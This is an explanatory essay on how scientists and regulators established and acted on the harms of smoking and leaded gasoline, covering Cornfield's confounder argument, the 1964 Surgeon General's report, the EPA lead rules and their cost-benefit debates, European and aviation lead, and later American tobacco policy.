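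Suppose that cigarettes are harmless and that a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. If a share *p* of a group carries the gene, the group's average risk is 1 + (*k* − 1)*p* times that of a person without it. Smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers. For the gene alone to produce that ratio, the share of smokers who carry it must be

share of smokers = 9 × share of non-smokers + 8 / (*k* − 1)

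The last term is always positive, though it becomes tiny if hardly anyone without the gene gets the disease. So the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. If 10 percent of non-smokers carry it, at least 90 percent of smokers must. If 20 percent of non-smokers carry it, 180 percent of smokers would have to, so it cannot explain the link at all. A gene with a more ordinary effect has even less room:

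| Non-smokers with the gene | Smokers who must have it, if only carriers get lung cancer | Smokers who must have it, if it raises the risk 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 51% |
| 5% | 45% | 87% |
| 10% | 90% | impossible |
| 20% | impossible | impossible |

The gene must also raise the risk of lung cancer at least ninefold. Otherwise, it could not produce a ninefold difference in risk between smokers and non-smokers, even if every smoker had it and no non-smoker did. The gene explanation is even harder to defend for heavy smokers, whose risk Cornfield and his colleagues put at about 60 times that of non-smokers, according to Zwahlen. A gene that explained this difference could be present in at most one non-smoker in 60, and if it were that common, every heavy smoker would need to have it.

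The same reasoning applies to any confounder, such as city air or an anxious temperament. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes Cornfield and his colleagues as writing that "no such agent has been found or suggested". Fisher could still say that someone might find one, but his argument now depended on a very peculiar gene for which he had no evidence.

This argument worked because the effect of smoking was so large. It would have helped Herbert Needleman much less in his dispute over lead, because a modest difference in family income or parents' education can produce a gap of four or five IQ points. Lung cancer took longer to appear than the harm from lead, but its cause was easier to prove once researchers looked for it.

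By the end of the 1950s, there was little scientific reason left to delay. Doubts about the 1950 studies had been reasonable, but the cohort studies resolved most of them within about six years. Cornfield and his colleagues thought scientists would generally have regarded the evidence as "beyond dispute" if tobacco had been a new product with no addicted customers and no powerful industry behind it.

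### Ten men to whom nobody objected

The government had already accepted the conclusion. In 1957 Surgeon General Leroy Burney called heavy smoking one of the causes of lung cancer, and in 1959 he called smoking the principal factor in the disease's rise. These statements changed little, and the tobacco companies, which had promised in the Frank Statement to pay for research, continued to present the question as open.

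In June 1961, four health organisations asked President Kennedy for a commission on tobacco. According to AJMC's *Surgeon General's 'Smoking and Health' Turns 50* (2013), they wanted a solution that would "interfere least with the freedom of industry". In early 1962, Britain's Royal College of Physicians reported that cigarette smoking caused lung cancer and bronchitis and probably contributed to heart disease. Burney's successor, Luther Terry, cited that report as one reason for a new American review. Another was a request from the Federal Trade Commission for advice on cigarette labels and advertising.

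The US Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health*, the 1964 report from this review, describes how Terry chose its authors. In July 1962 he met nine organisations, including the American Cancer Society, the American Medical Association and the Tobacco Institute, which represented the cigarette companies. They drew up a list of more than 150 scientists and doctors. Any organisation could strike off any name without giving a reason, and they took particular care to remove anyone who had taken a public position on smoking. Terry picked ten men from the rest, among them a statistician, a chemist, several pathologists and a surgeon.

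This excluded the people who knew the evidence best, but it gave Terry a panel that the tobacco companies could hardly call biased. The committee could still consult the excluded experts, and its acknowledgments include Doll, Hammond, Cornfield and Berkson, as well as Clarence Cook Little, who directed the industry's research programme. The tobacco companies had a say in choosing the members but no right to approve the committee's findings, whereas in 1924 the Ethyl Corporation had been able to approve the government's study of leaded gasoline before publication.

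Terry also split the work into two phases. The committee would decide only whether smoking harmed health, and others would decide later what to do about it. That made agreement easier, because members could declare cigarettes dangerous without defending a tax or a ban.

The committee met nine times between November 1962 and December 1963, and its members and staff went through about 7,000 studies. *Clearing the Air* (LeMaistre, Shopland and Farber, 2024) gives an inside account, since LeMaistre and Farber sat on the committee and Shopland worked for it. In May 1963, officials abruptly shortened the timetable. The members threatened to resign together and explain why at a press conference, and they regained control of the work.

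### Five tests for a cause

The members argued at length about the word "cause". They agreed that "statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship", so they would have to use judgment. They chose five criteria to guide their judgment, and said that none was enough alone.

Consistency meant that different researchers, using different methods, had found the same link. In 28 of the 29 case-control studies the committee reviewed, cigarette smoking was more common among lung cancer patients than in the comparison group. The exception was a study of women in which about half the families had not responded. Strength meant the size of the effect. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, smokers in the seven cohort studies died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers overall, with ratios in individual studies ranging from 4.9 to 20.2.

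The exposure also had to come before the disease, and the link had to be coherent, meaning that it fitted everything else scientists knew. Lung cancer had risen after cigarette smoking did, and more in men, who had taken up smoking earlier. Chemists had found seven compounds in tobacco smoke that caused cancer in animals, and pathologists had found abnormal cells far more often in smokers' airways than in non-smokers'. Seventh-day Adventist men, few of whom smoke, had a tenth of the expected number of lung cancers.

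The remaining criterion was specificity, the degree to which an exposure is linked to one particular disease. The evidence met this criterion least well, because cohort studies had also linked smoking to heart disease, bronchitis and other cancers. Critics found it suspicious that one habit was linked to so many illnesses. But tobacco smoke contains many chemicals that reach much of the body, so there is no strong reason to expect it to cause only one disease.

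The committee also reviewed two studies by the American Tobacco Company, which had found no extra deaths among its workers, who smoked heavily. The company had compared them with the general population, which includes people too ill to hold a job, and had not recorded which workers smoked. The committee rejected both studies for "major defects". As with Robert Kehoe's work on lead, a badly chosen comparison group could have hidden the harm.

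The members concluded that "cigarette smoking is causally related to lung cancer in men" and that its effect was far greater than that of all other factors. They wrote that the data for women were less extensive but pointed the same way. They also called smoking a hazard serious enough to warrant "appropriate remedial action", but left others to say what that action should be.

The government had the report printed under military-style secrecy. Terry released it in the State Department auditorium on a Saturday, when the stock market was closed and the Sunday papers were about to go to press. Officials banned smoking in the room, so some reporters went into the corridors to smoke. The Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke* reproduces press coverage of the release. *Life* magazine noted that others had said the same things before, but with less authority, and that the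 tobacco industry had approved the committee's members.

The industry did not accept the result, even after that approval. The Tobacco Institute said the report was not the final chapter. Less than a month later, the American Medical Association accepted $10 million from tobacco companies for research, and the association took more than a decade to issue an official statement on smoking, according to AJMC.

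### What the consensus did to smoking

Statisticians usually track American smoking by dividing the number of cigarettes sold each year by the number of adults. The figures below come from LeMaistre and colleagues, except for the decade after 1964 (AJMC) and for 2012 (the Surgeon General's 2014 review).

| Year | Cigarettes per adult |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 54 |
| 1930 | 1,485 |
| 1950 | 3,522 |
| 1963 | 4,345 |
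| Decade after 1964 | around 4,000 |
| 2012 | about 1,200 |
| 2022 | 759 |

Smoking fell by 15 percent in the three months after Terry's press conference, but by only 5 percent over the whole of 1964. Many people evidently tried to quit and then started again. Consumption fluctuated below its early-1960s peak until the early 1970s, when it began to fall steadily. The facts did not change behaviour quickly. Ten years after the government told Americans that cigarettes cause cancer, they were still smoking about eleven a day for every adult in the country.

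A drop of this size could still understate the report's effect, because smoking had been growing almost every year since 1900. Between 1950 and 1963, cigarettes per adult rose by about 1.6 percent a year. Ten more years at that rate would have brought the figure to about 5,100, over a thousand more than Americans actually smoked. This estimate is crude, and the report probably accounts for only part of the difference. Growth might have slowed anyway once most of the people inclined to smoke had started, and warning labels and the end of broadcast advertising came within the same ten years.

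## Was lead removed for health reasons or for catalytic converters?

Leaded gasoline, unlike cigarettes, damaged a product that another large industry sold. In the 1970s American carmakers began fitting new cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so those cars would have needed unleaded fuel even if lead had been harmless to children.

The role of catalytic converters gives pessimists strong evidence that lead was removed from gasoline through luck, which people exposed to some other slow harm can't count on. The strength of that evidence depends on how much of the lead was removed because of converters and how much because officials thought it was hurting people.

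### How lead ruins a converter

A catalytic converter is a canister in the exhaust pipe. In a common design, the exhaust gas flows through a honeycomb of narrow channels coated with porous alumina, which holds a little platinum or a similar metal. A gram of this alumina can have 100 square metres of surface. Carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen on the metal, at temperatures where they would not otherwise burn, and form carbon dioxide and water.

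Lead compounds in the exhaust settle on the catalyst's surface and stop these reactions. Harrison and Diwell explain in their 1985 patent, *Process for making a lead-tolerant catalyst system for purifying exhaust*, that this happens so quickly that nobody had used platinum catalysts commercially with leaded fuel. The driver may not notice, because the car still runs. But in the converters of the early 1980s, which also removed nitrogen oxides, lead poisoning raised a car's emissions of unburnt fuel by 500 percent and of carbon monoxide by 300 percent, according to *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985).

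Carmakers adopted converters because of the Clean Air Act of 1970, which called for deep cuts in carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel from new cars by the mid-1970s. The law was the work of Senator Edmund Muskie, who had questioned Kehoe and Patterson about lead four years earlier. General Motors, which had sold its stake in the Ethyl Corporation in 1962, announced in 1970 that it would install converters and that lead would therefore have to be removed from gasoline. Needleman and Gee report that Ethyl's managers considered this a betrayal.

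John Hrinevich, a General Motors engineer, recalled in *Converting the masses* (Environmental Protection, 1999) that "there was a lot of fear, because we didn't know how to do it". Cars with converters went on sale in late 1974 as 1975 models. By July 1976, one General Motors division had built ten million converters, according to The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry *10 Millionth Catalytic Converter Built by AC Spark Plug Division*.

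### Two rules in one year

The Clean Air Act gave the EPA two separate grounds for restricting a fuel additive. The agency could act if the additive would endanger public health, or if it would impair the devices that cleaned a car's exhaust. In 1973 the EPA issued one rule on each ground:

| | Unleaded fuel rule | Health-based phase-down |
|---|---|---|
| Date | January 1973 | December 1973 |
| Purpose | Protect converters | Reduce people's exposure to lead |
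| Main requirement | Filling stations offer a grade with at most 0.05 grams of lead a gallon | Refineries cut the average across all their gasoline from about 2.4 grams a gallon to 0.5 by around 1980 |
| Cars it affected | New cars with converters | Mostly older cars |

The unleaded fuel rule was expensive for refiners. Lead was a cheap way to raise octane, a fuel's resistance to knock, and without it refiners had to process gasoline much more to get the same octane, according to the history of science magazine Distillations. But carmakers needed unleaded fuel, so a powerful industry supported the rule.

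The health rule had no such backing. Its opponents argued that it was unnecessary, because lead would disappear anyway as people replaced their old cars with ones that had converters. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule at the EPA in the early 1970s, answered that this would take many years, and children would be exposed to lead all that time. They also wanted an "insurance policy" in case someone invented a way of cleaning exhaust that worked with leaded fuel, so they wrote a rule that did not depend on converters.

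The evidence for limiting lead also had to change. The first proposal, in February 1972, aimed to keep lead in city air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre, and relied on an equation that predicted blood lead from air lead. Critics objected that the studies behind the equation had not allowed for other sources of lead. Bridbord then used an official notice to ask scientists seven questions, including how dangerous settled lead dust was to children. The replies persuaded the agency to emphasise contaminated dirt and dust, and to limit lead in gasoline without promising any particular level in the air.

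The drafters of the rule limiting lead in gasoline deliberately left out Clair Patterson's work, although they thought he was probably right. His findings were hard to convert into a limit. The lead industry had also spent years attacking them, and the drafters feared that if the rule relied on his studies, a successful court challenge to those studies could overturn it.

Much of the opposition came from inside the government. Elliot Richardson, the secretary of health, wrote that there was "no firm evidence" that lead from gasoline harmed the general public. Some health officials also feared that a campaign against gasoline would take attention and money away from lead paint. That worry was reasonable, since paint caused the most severe poisonings and was still killing children.

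The Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, and drivers queued for blocks to buy fuel. The EPA estimated that making gasoline with less lead would use an extra 30,000 barrels of oil a day. On 2 December, a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* put the figure at a million barrels and showed a barrel with an American flag on it emptying into a manhole.

By then the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had gone to court to force a decision, and on 28 October the judges had given the EPA 30 days. The White House budget office reviewed the rule, and the departments of health, commerce and transportation all opposed it. The EPA sent Hanson, who was in his first full-time job, to defend it alone. He later learned that he was chosen because many people expected him to lose. But the budget office's deputy director, John Sawhill, took the EPA's side, and Bridbord and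 Hanson think the rule might never have appeared without him. They are describing their own achievement, so they may exaggerate the odds against it, but the rule does seem to have needed some luck, even though it did not depend on catalytic converters.

### The court allows action on risk

The Ethyl Corporation, DuPont and other companies sued the EPA. In January 1975 a panel of three federal appeals judges set the health rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious". The full court reheard the case, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, and upheld the rule by five votes to four in March 1976. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

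The case was largely a dispute over the words "will endanger" in the Clean Air Act. The companies argued that the EPA had to prove leaded gasoline had already harmed people. The majority held that a significant risk of harm was enough, because under a precautionary law, regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm".

The court also let the EPA consider lead from gasoline together with lead from other sources. This matters for slow-building harm because, if regulators had needed to show that each source was dangerous by itself, the makers of paint, gasoline and food cans could each have blamed the others. A child could then have been poisoned by the combined lead from products that were each legally safe.

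After the decision, the EPA no longer had to wait for proof of injury, which Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation had demanded in 1925. It still had to produce evidence of a risk, and refiners did not have to prove that leaded gasoline was safe. In 1977 Congress wrote a similar standard into the law, which now covers additives that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health.

One different vote could have delayed the phase-down for years, because the strongest evidence, from children's teeth and the national blood survey, came later.

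### Nearly weaker, then much stronger

Soon after taking office in January 1981, President Reagan set up a task force on "regulatory relief" under Vice President Bush. The lead limits were among its first targets. In February 1982, on its recommendation, the EPA proposed to give small refineries more time and asked for comments on relaxing the limit for large ones. *Applying Cost-Benefit to Past Decisions* (Ackerman, Heinzerling and Massey, 2005) repeats a report that the agency's head, Ann Gorsuch, winked when representatives of the Ethyl Corporation asked whether she would enforce the existing limits.

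News of the plan caused a public outcry, and in October 1982 the EPA tightened the rules instead. The 1973 limit was an average over all the gasoline a refinery made, so a refinery that sold more unleaded fuel could put more lead in the rest. The new rule allowed 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline, however much unleaded a refinery sold. The EPA expected this to cut lead use by about a third more than the old rule would have.

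The 1982 rule also let refiners trade lead allowances. A refinery could make a million gallons with 1.3 grams of lead in each if it paid another refinery to make a million gallons with only 0.9. The average was still 1.1, but the refineries that could remove lead most cheaply removed more of it. In a typical quarter, about three-quarters of refineries bought or sold allowances, according to *Phasing Down Lead in Gasoline* (1985), an issue of the agency's magazine, EPA Journal. From 1985, refiners could also save unused allowances for the next two years, which the EPA expected to cut their costs by more than $200 million.

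Gorsuch resigned in March 1983 over a toxic waste scandal. William Ruckelshaus, the agency's first head, returned to replace her, and his deputy, Alvin Alm, asked the economics office to study a further cut in lead. Alm later wrote that he got the idea through "a chance encounter". In one account he met a lobbyist for makers of ethanol, which can replace lead in gasoline, and in another, a lawyer for the Environmental Defense Fund.

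The agency also had a practical reason to act, because drivers were putting leaded fuel in cars that had converters. Regular leaded gasoline cost about seven cents a gallon less than unleaded, and many drivers thought engines ran better on it. A 1983 survey found that about 16 percent of the cars that needed unleaded fuel were running on leaded. As a result, the EPA raised its 1982 forecast of how much lead refiners would use in 1988 from 21.4 billion grams to 35.7 billion.

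Opponents of the 1973 health rule had been too confident that catalytic converters would get rid of leaded gasoline. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that without a new rule, leaded fuel would never fall below 20 percent of gasoline sales. In March 1985, the EPA lowered the limit of 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline to 0.50 grams starting that July and 0.10 grams starting in January 1986.

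A rough calculation shows how much each step contributed. A little over 40 percent of the gasoline sold in 1985 was leaded. Suppose that the share was exactly 40 percent, that unleaded fuel contained no lead at all, and that without any limits refiners would have kept putting 2.4 grams in each leaded gallon:

| Rules | Average lead per gallon of all gasoline |
|---|---|
| None, with all gasoline leaded | 2.40 grams |
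| Unleaded fuel for cars with converters | 0.96 grams |
| The same, plus the 1982 limit | 0.44 grams |
| The same, plus the 1986 limit | 0.04 grams |

On these assumptions, unleaded fuel for converters removed 60 percent of the lead and the limits removed nearly all the rest. But this split counts the converters first. A limit of 0.10 grams on every gallon would have removed 96 percent of the lead even without converters. Because the two policies overlapped, no calculation can divide the credit between them exactly. The 1985 rule was meant both to protect converters, which cheap leaded fuel was destroying, and to reduce children's exposure to lead.

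### What the EPA counted in 1985

To estimate the cost of the new limit, Schwartz and colleagues used a computer model of the country's refineries. They found the cheapest way to meet the demand for fuel under the old limit, then did the same under the new one, and took the difference. They estimated the benefits separately. These are the figures for 1986, in 1983 dollars:

| | Millions of dollars |
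|---|---|
| Children's medical care and special education | 600 |
| Less pollution from damaged converters | 222 |
| Lower maintenance costs for vehicles | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| **Total benefits without blood pressure** | **1,924** |
| Cost of refining | 608 |
| **Net benefit without blood pressure** | **1,316** |
| Less illness and death from high blood pressure | 5,897 |
| **Net benefit with blood pressure** | **7,213** |

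The EPA expected that in 1986 the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 µg/dL, the level at which doctors were supposed to investigate. For each child it counted about $900 of medical care and $2,600 of special education, assuming that about a fifth of these children would need three years of part-time help. The total for children is therefore about $600 million.

This leaves out most of the harm lead is now known for. The EPA put no value on lower IQ itself or on any effect in children whose blood lead would have stayed below 25 µg/dL anyway. Bernard Goldstein, its head of research, told *EPA Journal* that he thought lead probably did affect IQ at low levels, but that the agency had not counted this because nobody had proved it.

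The largest benefit outside blood pressure was cheaper vehicle maintenance, because leaded gasoline fouled spark plugs, corroded exhaust systems and made drivers change their oil more often. Schwartz and colleagues estimated that the new limit would save about $17 a year for a vehicle driven 10,000 miles. Maintenance savings alone exceeded the cost of the rule, so it would have been worthwhile even if lead had been harmless.

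Most of the blood-pressure figure comes from preventing deaths. Two new studies had linked blood lead to blood pressure in men, and the EPA used one of them to estimate that the rule would prevent about 5,100 deaths in 1986 among white men aged 40 to 59. It valued each prevented death at $1 million, near the bottom of its official range. The studies were so recent that the agency did not rely on them for its decision, and Goldstein called the causal link unproven. Even without the blood-pressure benefits, the rule's estimated benefits were about three times its costs.

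### Would lead have failed the test in 1973?

Supporters of cost-benefit analysis often cite the 1985 decision to show that the method can favour regulation. Ackerman and colleagues object that this decision came only at the end of lead's removal. The EPA adopted the 1973 rule without putting a value on its benefits, and said so. The 1985 analysis relied on the national blood survey, whose evidence depended on the fall in lead that the 1973 rule had begun. Ackerman and colleagues argue that if the government had insisted on a favourable analysis before acting, "we might still be waiting now".

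They add that the result depended on who did the calculation. In 2000 the economist Randall Lutter proposed valuing a child's protection from lead by what parents spend on chelation, a drug treatment that removes lead from the body. He concluded that the EPA might have overstated the benefits by up to a factor of eight. But chelation works only for severe poisoning, so parents have little reason to buy it for a child with a moderate lead level, however much they care about the harm.

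Carlin (2005) replied in *The New Challenge to Cost-Benefit Analysis*, published in *Regulation* magazine. He was an EPA economist giving his own views, and he had a stake in the argument because Ackerman and colleagues had also criticised a 1960s study of Grand Canyon dams that he co-wrote. He argued that an analyst in 1973 could have used reasonable assumptions, or described benefits without pricing them. Removing the first and largest part of a pollutant also usually costs less for the good it does than removing the last part. He said the result of a 1973 analysis was uncertain and would only have been advisory, since the Clean Air Act generally did not let the EPA base decisions on economic efficiency.

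Carlin is right that the rule would not obviously have failed. The EPA expected it to add less than a tenth of a cent to the cost of a gallon, or under a dollar a year for a driver who bought 700 gallons. There was also some evidence on maintenance. In the 1960s the Ethyl Corporation itself tested 64 matched pairs of cars, running one car in each pair on leaded fuel and the other on unleaded. Sixteen of the leaded cars needed valve repairs, compared with six of the unleaded cars, but four unleaded cars and only one leaded car needed a new cylinder head.

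Ackerman and colleagues have the better argument about what would probably have happened. In 1973 the companies predicted that a million barrels of oil a day would be lost and up to 50 refineries would close, while the EPA had no figure for the benefit to children. An analyst who wanted to stop the rule could easily have produced numbers against it. Only one small refinery's closure was eventually blamed on the lead rules, but nobody could have shown in advance that there would be so few.

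### British children and German trees

Europe is a useful comparison because it limited lead well before it had converters. West Germany cut the maximum from the usual 0.6 grams a litre to 0.4 in 1972 and 0.15 in 1976. Nigel Haigh, who wrote the account of European policy in Needleman and Gee's history, says the German and British governments first acted on scientific advice, without much public pressure. Britain moved more slowly, possibly because it had Europe's largest lead-additive factory.

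The limits had a large effect. Lead emissions from road traffic in Europe fell from 119,000 tonnes in 1975 to 62,000 in 1985, even though people were driving more. Converters cannot explain the fall, because cars fitted with them only reached European roads in 1985, according to AECC's *Emissions Control Technologies to meet current and future European vehicle emissions legislation* (2020), a report by the makers of emission controls.

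Removing the remaining lead was harder. In 1981 the British government chose a limit of 0.15 grams a litre and rejected unleaded petrol, after the health and environment ministries lost an argument with transport, energy and the treasury. Then a new group, the Campaign for Lead-Free Air, began to lobby with money from a millionaire. In April 1983 an official commission recommended that all new cars run on unleaded petrol as soon as practicable. The government accepted this within half an hour of publication. Haigh attributes its haste to the campaign and an approaching election.

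Britain could not act alone, because European law did not let a member state set a lead limit below 0.15 grams per litre. The European Commission at first reacted negatively to Britain's proposal. But Germans had become alarmed that their forests were dying, partly because of air pollution. Germany wanted catalytic converters to cut nitrogen oxides from cars, so it needed unleaded petrol. Germany, the Netherlands and Denmark supported the British proposal, and in 1985 the European Community required every member state to have unleaded petrol on sale by October 1989.

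Haigh calls the timing "pure chance" and thinks the directive might have failed, or come later, without either concern. Drivers then switched to unleaded petrol at very different speeds from country to country. By 1995 it had more than 80 percent of the market in Germany and Sweden, where it was cheaper than leaded or many cars had converters, but less than 30 percent in France, Greece and Portugal. The European Union's emission standards did not effectively require converters on new petrol cars until 1993.

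### The last countries and the last engines

Elsewhere the phase-out took much longer. In many poorer countries, drivers had older cars without converters, and refineries lacked the equipment to replace the octane that lead had provided. In 2002 the UN Environment Programme began a campaign with governments and companies to end the use of leaded fuel. Countries in sub-Saharan Africa had stopped selling it by 2006. Some sellers fought to keep their customers. In 2010 Innospec, a company that had grown out of the British lead additive business, pleaded guilty in London to bribing Indonesian officials to buy tetraethyl lead.

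The phase-out ended in Algeria in 2021, 35 years after the American limit fell to 0.10 grams. Many of the countries that stopped late did so while most of their cars had no converter to protect, which weakens the claim that only converters could get rid of lead. But these countries benefited from earlier decisions, because by then refiners knew how to make unleaded fuel, carmakers sold engines designed for it, and researchers had measured what lead did to children.

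Small aircraft with piston engines still burn leaded fuel. Many have high-compression engines that need 100-octane gasoline, and engine knock is far more dangerous in the air than on the road. These aircraft have no catalytic converters for lead to damage. In October 2023 the EPA formally found that lead from these aircraft endangers public health, and estimated that they produced about 70 percent of the lead still entering American air.

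The Federal Aviation Administration has approved an unleaded 100-octane fuel for piston aircraft, but only a handful of airports had sold it by 2025. In 2024 Congress required airports that had been selling leaded fuel to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they could offer an approved unleaded fuel that suits nearly all piston aircraft. So in late 2026, leaded aviation fuel remains legal in the United States, three decades after the ban for road vehicles. Pilots have better safety reasons for delay than drivers had, and they use far less fuel. Still, the delay suggests that removing lead can be slow when health is the main argument and no other industry wants the lead gone.

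### If converters had tolerated lead

Haigh asks what would have happened in Europe if someone had invented a converter that worked with leaded petrol. Several companies were trying to make one. *Catalytic Purification of Automotive Exhaust Gases Under European Conditions* (Koberstein, Pletka and Völker, 1980) reports that catalysts still met the German environment agency's proposed standards after 50,000 kilometres on petrol with 0.15 grams of lead a litre. In *Car Exhaust Catalysts for Europe* (1981), researchers at Johnson Matthey, a British catalyst maker, reported that their lead-tolerant catalyst had also lasted 50,000 kilometres on the road. They developed it because they thought Europe was unlikely to adopt lead-free petrol in the foreseeable future.

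Neither result proves that such a converter would have sold. American law required emission controls to last 50,000 miles (80,000 kilometres), and according to the 1985 Johnson Matthey patent, earlier attempts at lead-tolerant catalysts had not been good enough for commercial use. But the idea was plausible, and there were other ways to keep lead in fuel. *Control of Particulate Lead Emissions from Automobiles* (1972) describes exhaust traps that caught 82 to 91 percent of a car's lead and seemed likely to last as long as the car. It also reports that a trap combined with a system that cleaned exhaust without a catalyst still cut lead emissions by 85 percent. Bridbord and Hanson say that fitting traps to existing cars proved impractical for legal and technical reasons.

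The limits that governments set for health reasons suggest roughly what would have happened without converters. These limits were nearly the same in the United States, with converters, and in Europe, without them. The American limit of 1973 was 0.5 grams of lead a gallon, and the European limit was 0.15 grams a litre, or about 0.57 grams a gallon. Both were roughly three-quarters to four-fifths below what refiners had been using.

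Schwartz and colleagues estimated that gasoline supplied about half of the lead in Americans' blood during the 1970s. For a young child with the average level of 15 µg/dL, that is about 7.5 µg/dL. Cutting that by three-quarters to four-fifths would have left 1.5 to 2 µg/dL from gasoline. On this estimate, the health limits could have achieved most of the improvement without converters. The remaining lead would still have mattered, because the first few micrograms seem to do the most damage, and it would have grown as people drove more.

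Governments might later have removed the remaining lead even without converters. In the 1985 analysis, the benefits come to almost three times the cost, excluding the $222 million from protecting converters. It is less certain that governments would have taken the first step. By 1973 carmakers had accepted unleaded fuel and refiners had to produce it, yet the health rule got through the White House only because one official supported it, and through the appeals court by one vote. Without converters, General Motors would have had little reason to break with the oil and lead industries, and the EPA would have faced opposition from all three.

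## What brought smoking down after 1964?

The share of American adults who smoke has fallen for sixty years, from 42.4 percent in 1965 to 11.6 percent in 2022, according to the CDC's *Notes from the Field*. Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo (2026) give a preliminary figure of 9.1 percent for 2025 in *Early Release of Selected Estimates*. The rates for 1980 and 1995 in the table come from *Regulatory Efforts*, a chapter of a 2000 Surgeon General's report.

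| Year | Adults who smoked | What had happened by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 42.4% | Congress had just required a warning label |
| 1980 | 33.5% | Cigarette commercials had left radio and television, and some states had limited smoking in public places |
| 1995 | 24.7% | The surgeon general had linked other people's smoke to lung cancer, but no cigarette company had yet paid damages to a smoker |
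| 2025 | 9.1% | The states had settled with the companies, prices had risen steeply, and about half the states had banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars |

The surgeon general's report of 1964 gave people a reason to quit, but many who knew its conclusion went on smoking, so something else was needed to bring smoking down. People who favour the conditional reading often point to the lawsuits of the 1990s, which exposed what the companies knew. Their case is weaker if labels, taxes and smoking bans were already reducing smoking.

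### A label that protected the companies

A week after the 1964 report came out, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, proposed to act on it, and in June it announced a rule that would require every pack and advertisement to warn that smoking is dangerous to health. Tobacco companies offered a voluntary code instead. They promised to stop aiming advertisements at young people or suggesting that smoking led to sexual and social success, and to let an independent administrator fine violators $100,000.

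The FTC postponed its rule after hearings in Congress, and Congress then passed a weaker law. From 1966, each pack carried the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health" in small print on a side panel. The law's preemption clause barred federal agencies, states and cities from requiring any other health message on a pack, and barred the FTC from requiring warnings in advertisements until mid-1969. Representative John Moss of California objected that health authorities might later need something stronger. Soon after the law passed, the companies dropped the enforcement provisions of their code. Luther Terry, who had released the 1964 report as surgeon general, later called the law a "hoax on the American people".

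There is little sign that the label persuaded many smokers to quit. In 1981 the FTC's staff concluded that it had hardly affected what people knew or thought about smoking, because it was abstract, too familiar and hard to remember. Congress replaced it in 1984 with four rotating warnings that named particular diseases, but left out the references to addiction and death that the commission wanted.

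The warning label had a larger effect in court. For the next thirty years, when sick smokers sued, the companies' lawyers could argue that the label had warned them of the risk.

### Free advertisements against smoking

In 1966 the lawyer John Banzhaf complained to the Federal Communications Commission about cigarette commercials. The commission's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters that covered a controversial public issue to present both sides. Nobody had applied the doctrine to advertising before, but in June 1967 the commission agreed with Banzhaf and ordered stations to give significant time to the case against smoking. In practice, according to the Surgeon General's history, stations had to run one free anti-smoking advertisement for every three cigarette commercials.

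When Congress considered banning cigarette commercials in 1969, the tobacco industry agreed to a ban, which took effect on 2 January 1971. Only broadcasters, who stood to lose advertising income, challenged it in court. They lost two to one, and the dissenting judge, J. Skelly Wright, warned that the ban would help the tobacco companies. Once the commercials ended, stations no longer had to run the anti-smoking messages that answered them.

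Wright seems to have been right, at least for a few years. Cigarette consumption per adult generally fell while the free anti-smoking advertisements ran. After they disappeared, it levelled off and then rose. Some analysts concluded that these advertisements had discouraged smoking more than cigarette commercials had encouraged it.

However, cigarette prices confound this evidence. After adjusting for inflation, cigarettes became more expensive in the 1960s and cheaper in the 1970s, which alone would have pushed smoking down and then up. With only one country and one policy change, nobody can cleanly separate the effect of prices from that of the policy.

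After the ban, the companies moved their marketing money into print, sports sponsorship and branded T-shirts and caps. Their spending on advertising and promotion rose from $1.24 billion in 1980 to about $6 billion in 1993. The share of adults who smoked still fell by roughly a quarter over that period, though the marketing may well have slowed the decline.

### Other people's smoke

As the scientific dispute became harder to win, the tobacco companies shifted to arguing that adults knew the risk of smoking and had a right to take it. Even health officials behaved as though they agreed. In 1969, when four senior officials, including Surgeon General William Stewart, asked Congress for stronger warnings, a congressman pointed out that all four smoked. One of them, Paul Kotin, called his pipe "a risk I am willing to take".

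The argument that smoking is a personal choice is hard to rebut when only the smoker bears the risk, but it does not justify exposing a colleague at the next desk to smoke. In 1971 Surgeon General Jesse Steinfeld called for a bill of rights for non-smokers, and local groups such as Group Against Smokers' Pollution began to press for separate sections. Arizona passed the first statewide law against smoking in public places in 1973, after a campaign started by a private citizen, Betty Carnes. In 1975 Minnesota passed a law requiring no-smoking areas in buildings open to the public.

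Courts also began to protect people from others' smoke. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries* describes the case of Donna Shimp, an office worker who sued the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company in 1976 for a smoke-free workplace. The company already banned smoking around its equipment to prevent damage. The judge ordered it to protect Shimp as well, and held that people's right to risk their own health does not let them risk the health of those who have to work beside them.

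All this came before researchers had good evidence that second-hand smoke caused fatal disease. Non-smokers mostly complained that it was unpleasant or made them feel ill. In early 1981, the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women had a higher rate of lung cancer if their husbands smoked. Because none of the women smoked, their own habits could not explain the difference.

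In a 1986 review, the National Research Council estimated that second-hand smoke raised a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer by about 30 percent. In another review that year, the surgeon general called it a cause of disease in healthy non-smokers and said that separating smokers within the same air space might reduce exposure but would not end it. That second finding undermined the usual compromise of a smoking section at the back of the room.

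Critics called the evidence on second-hand smoke weak, and it was certainly weaker than the evidence on smoking. A smoker's risk of lung cancer is about ten times a non-smoker's, and only a very unusual confounder could explain a difference that large. Differences in diet or income could more easily explain the 30 percent increase linked to second-hand smoke. But chemists knew that second-hand smoke contained the same carcinogens smokers inhale, so it was reasonable to expect a small dose to have a small effect.

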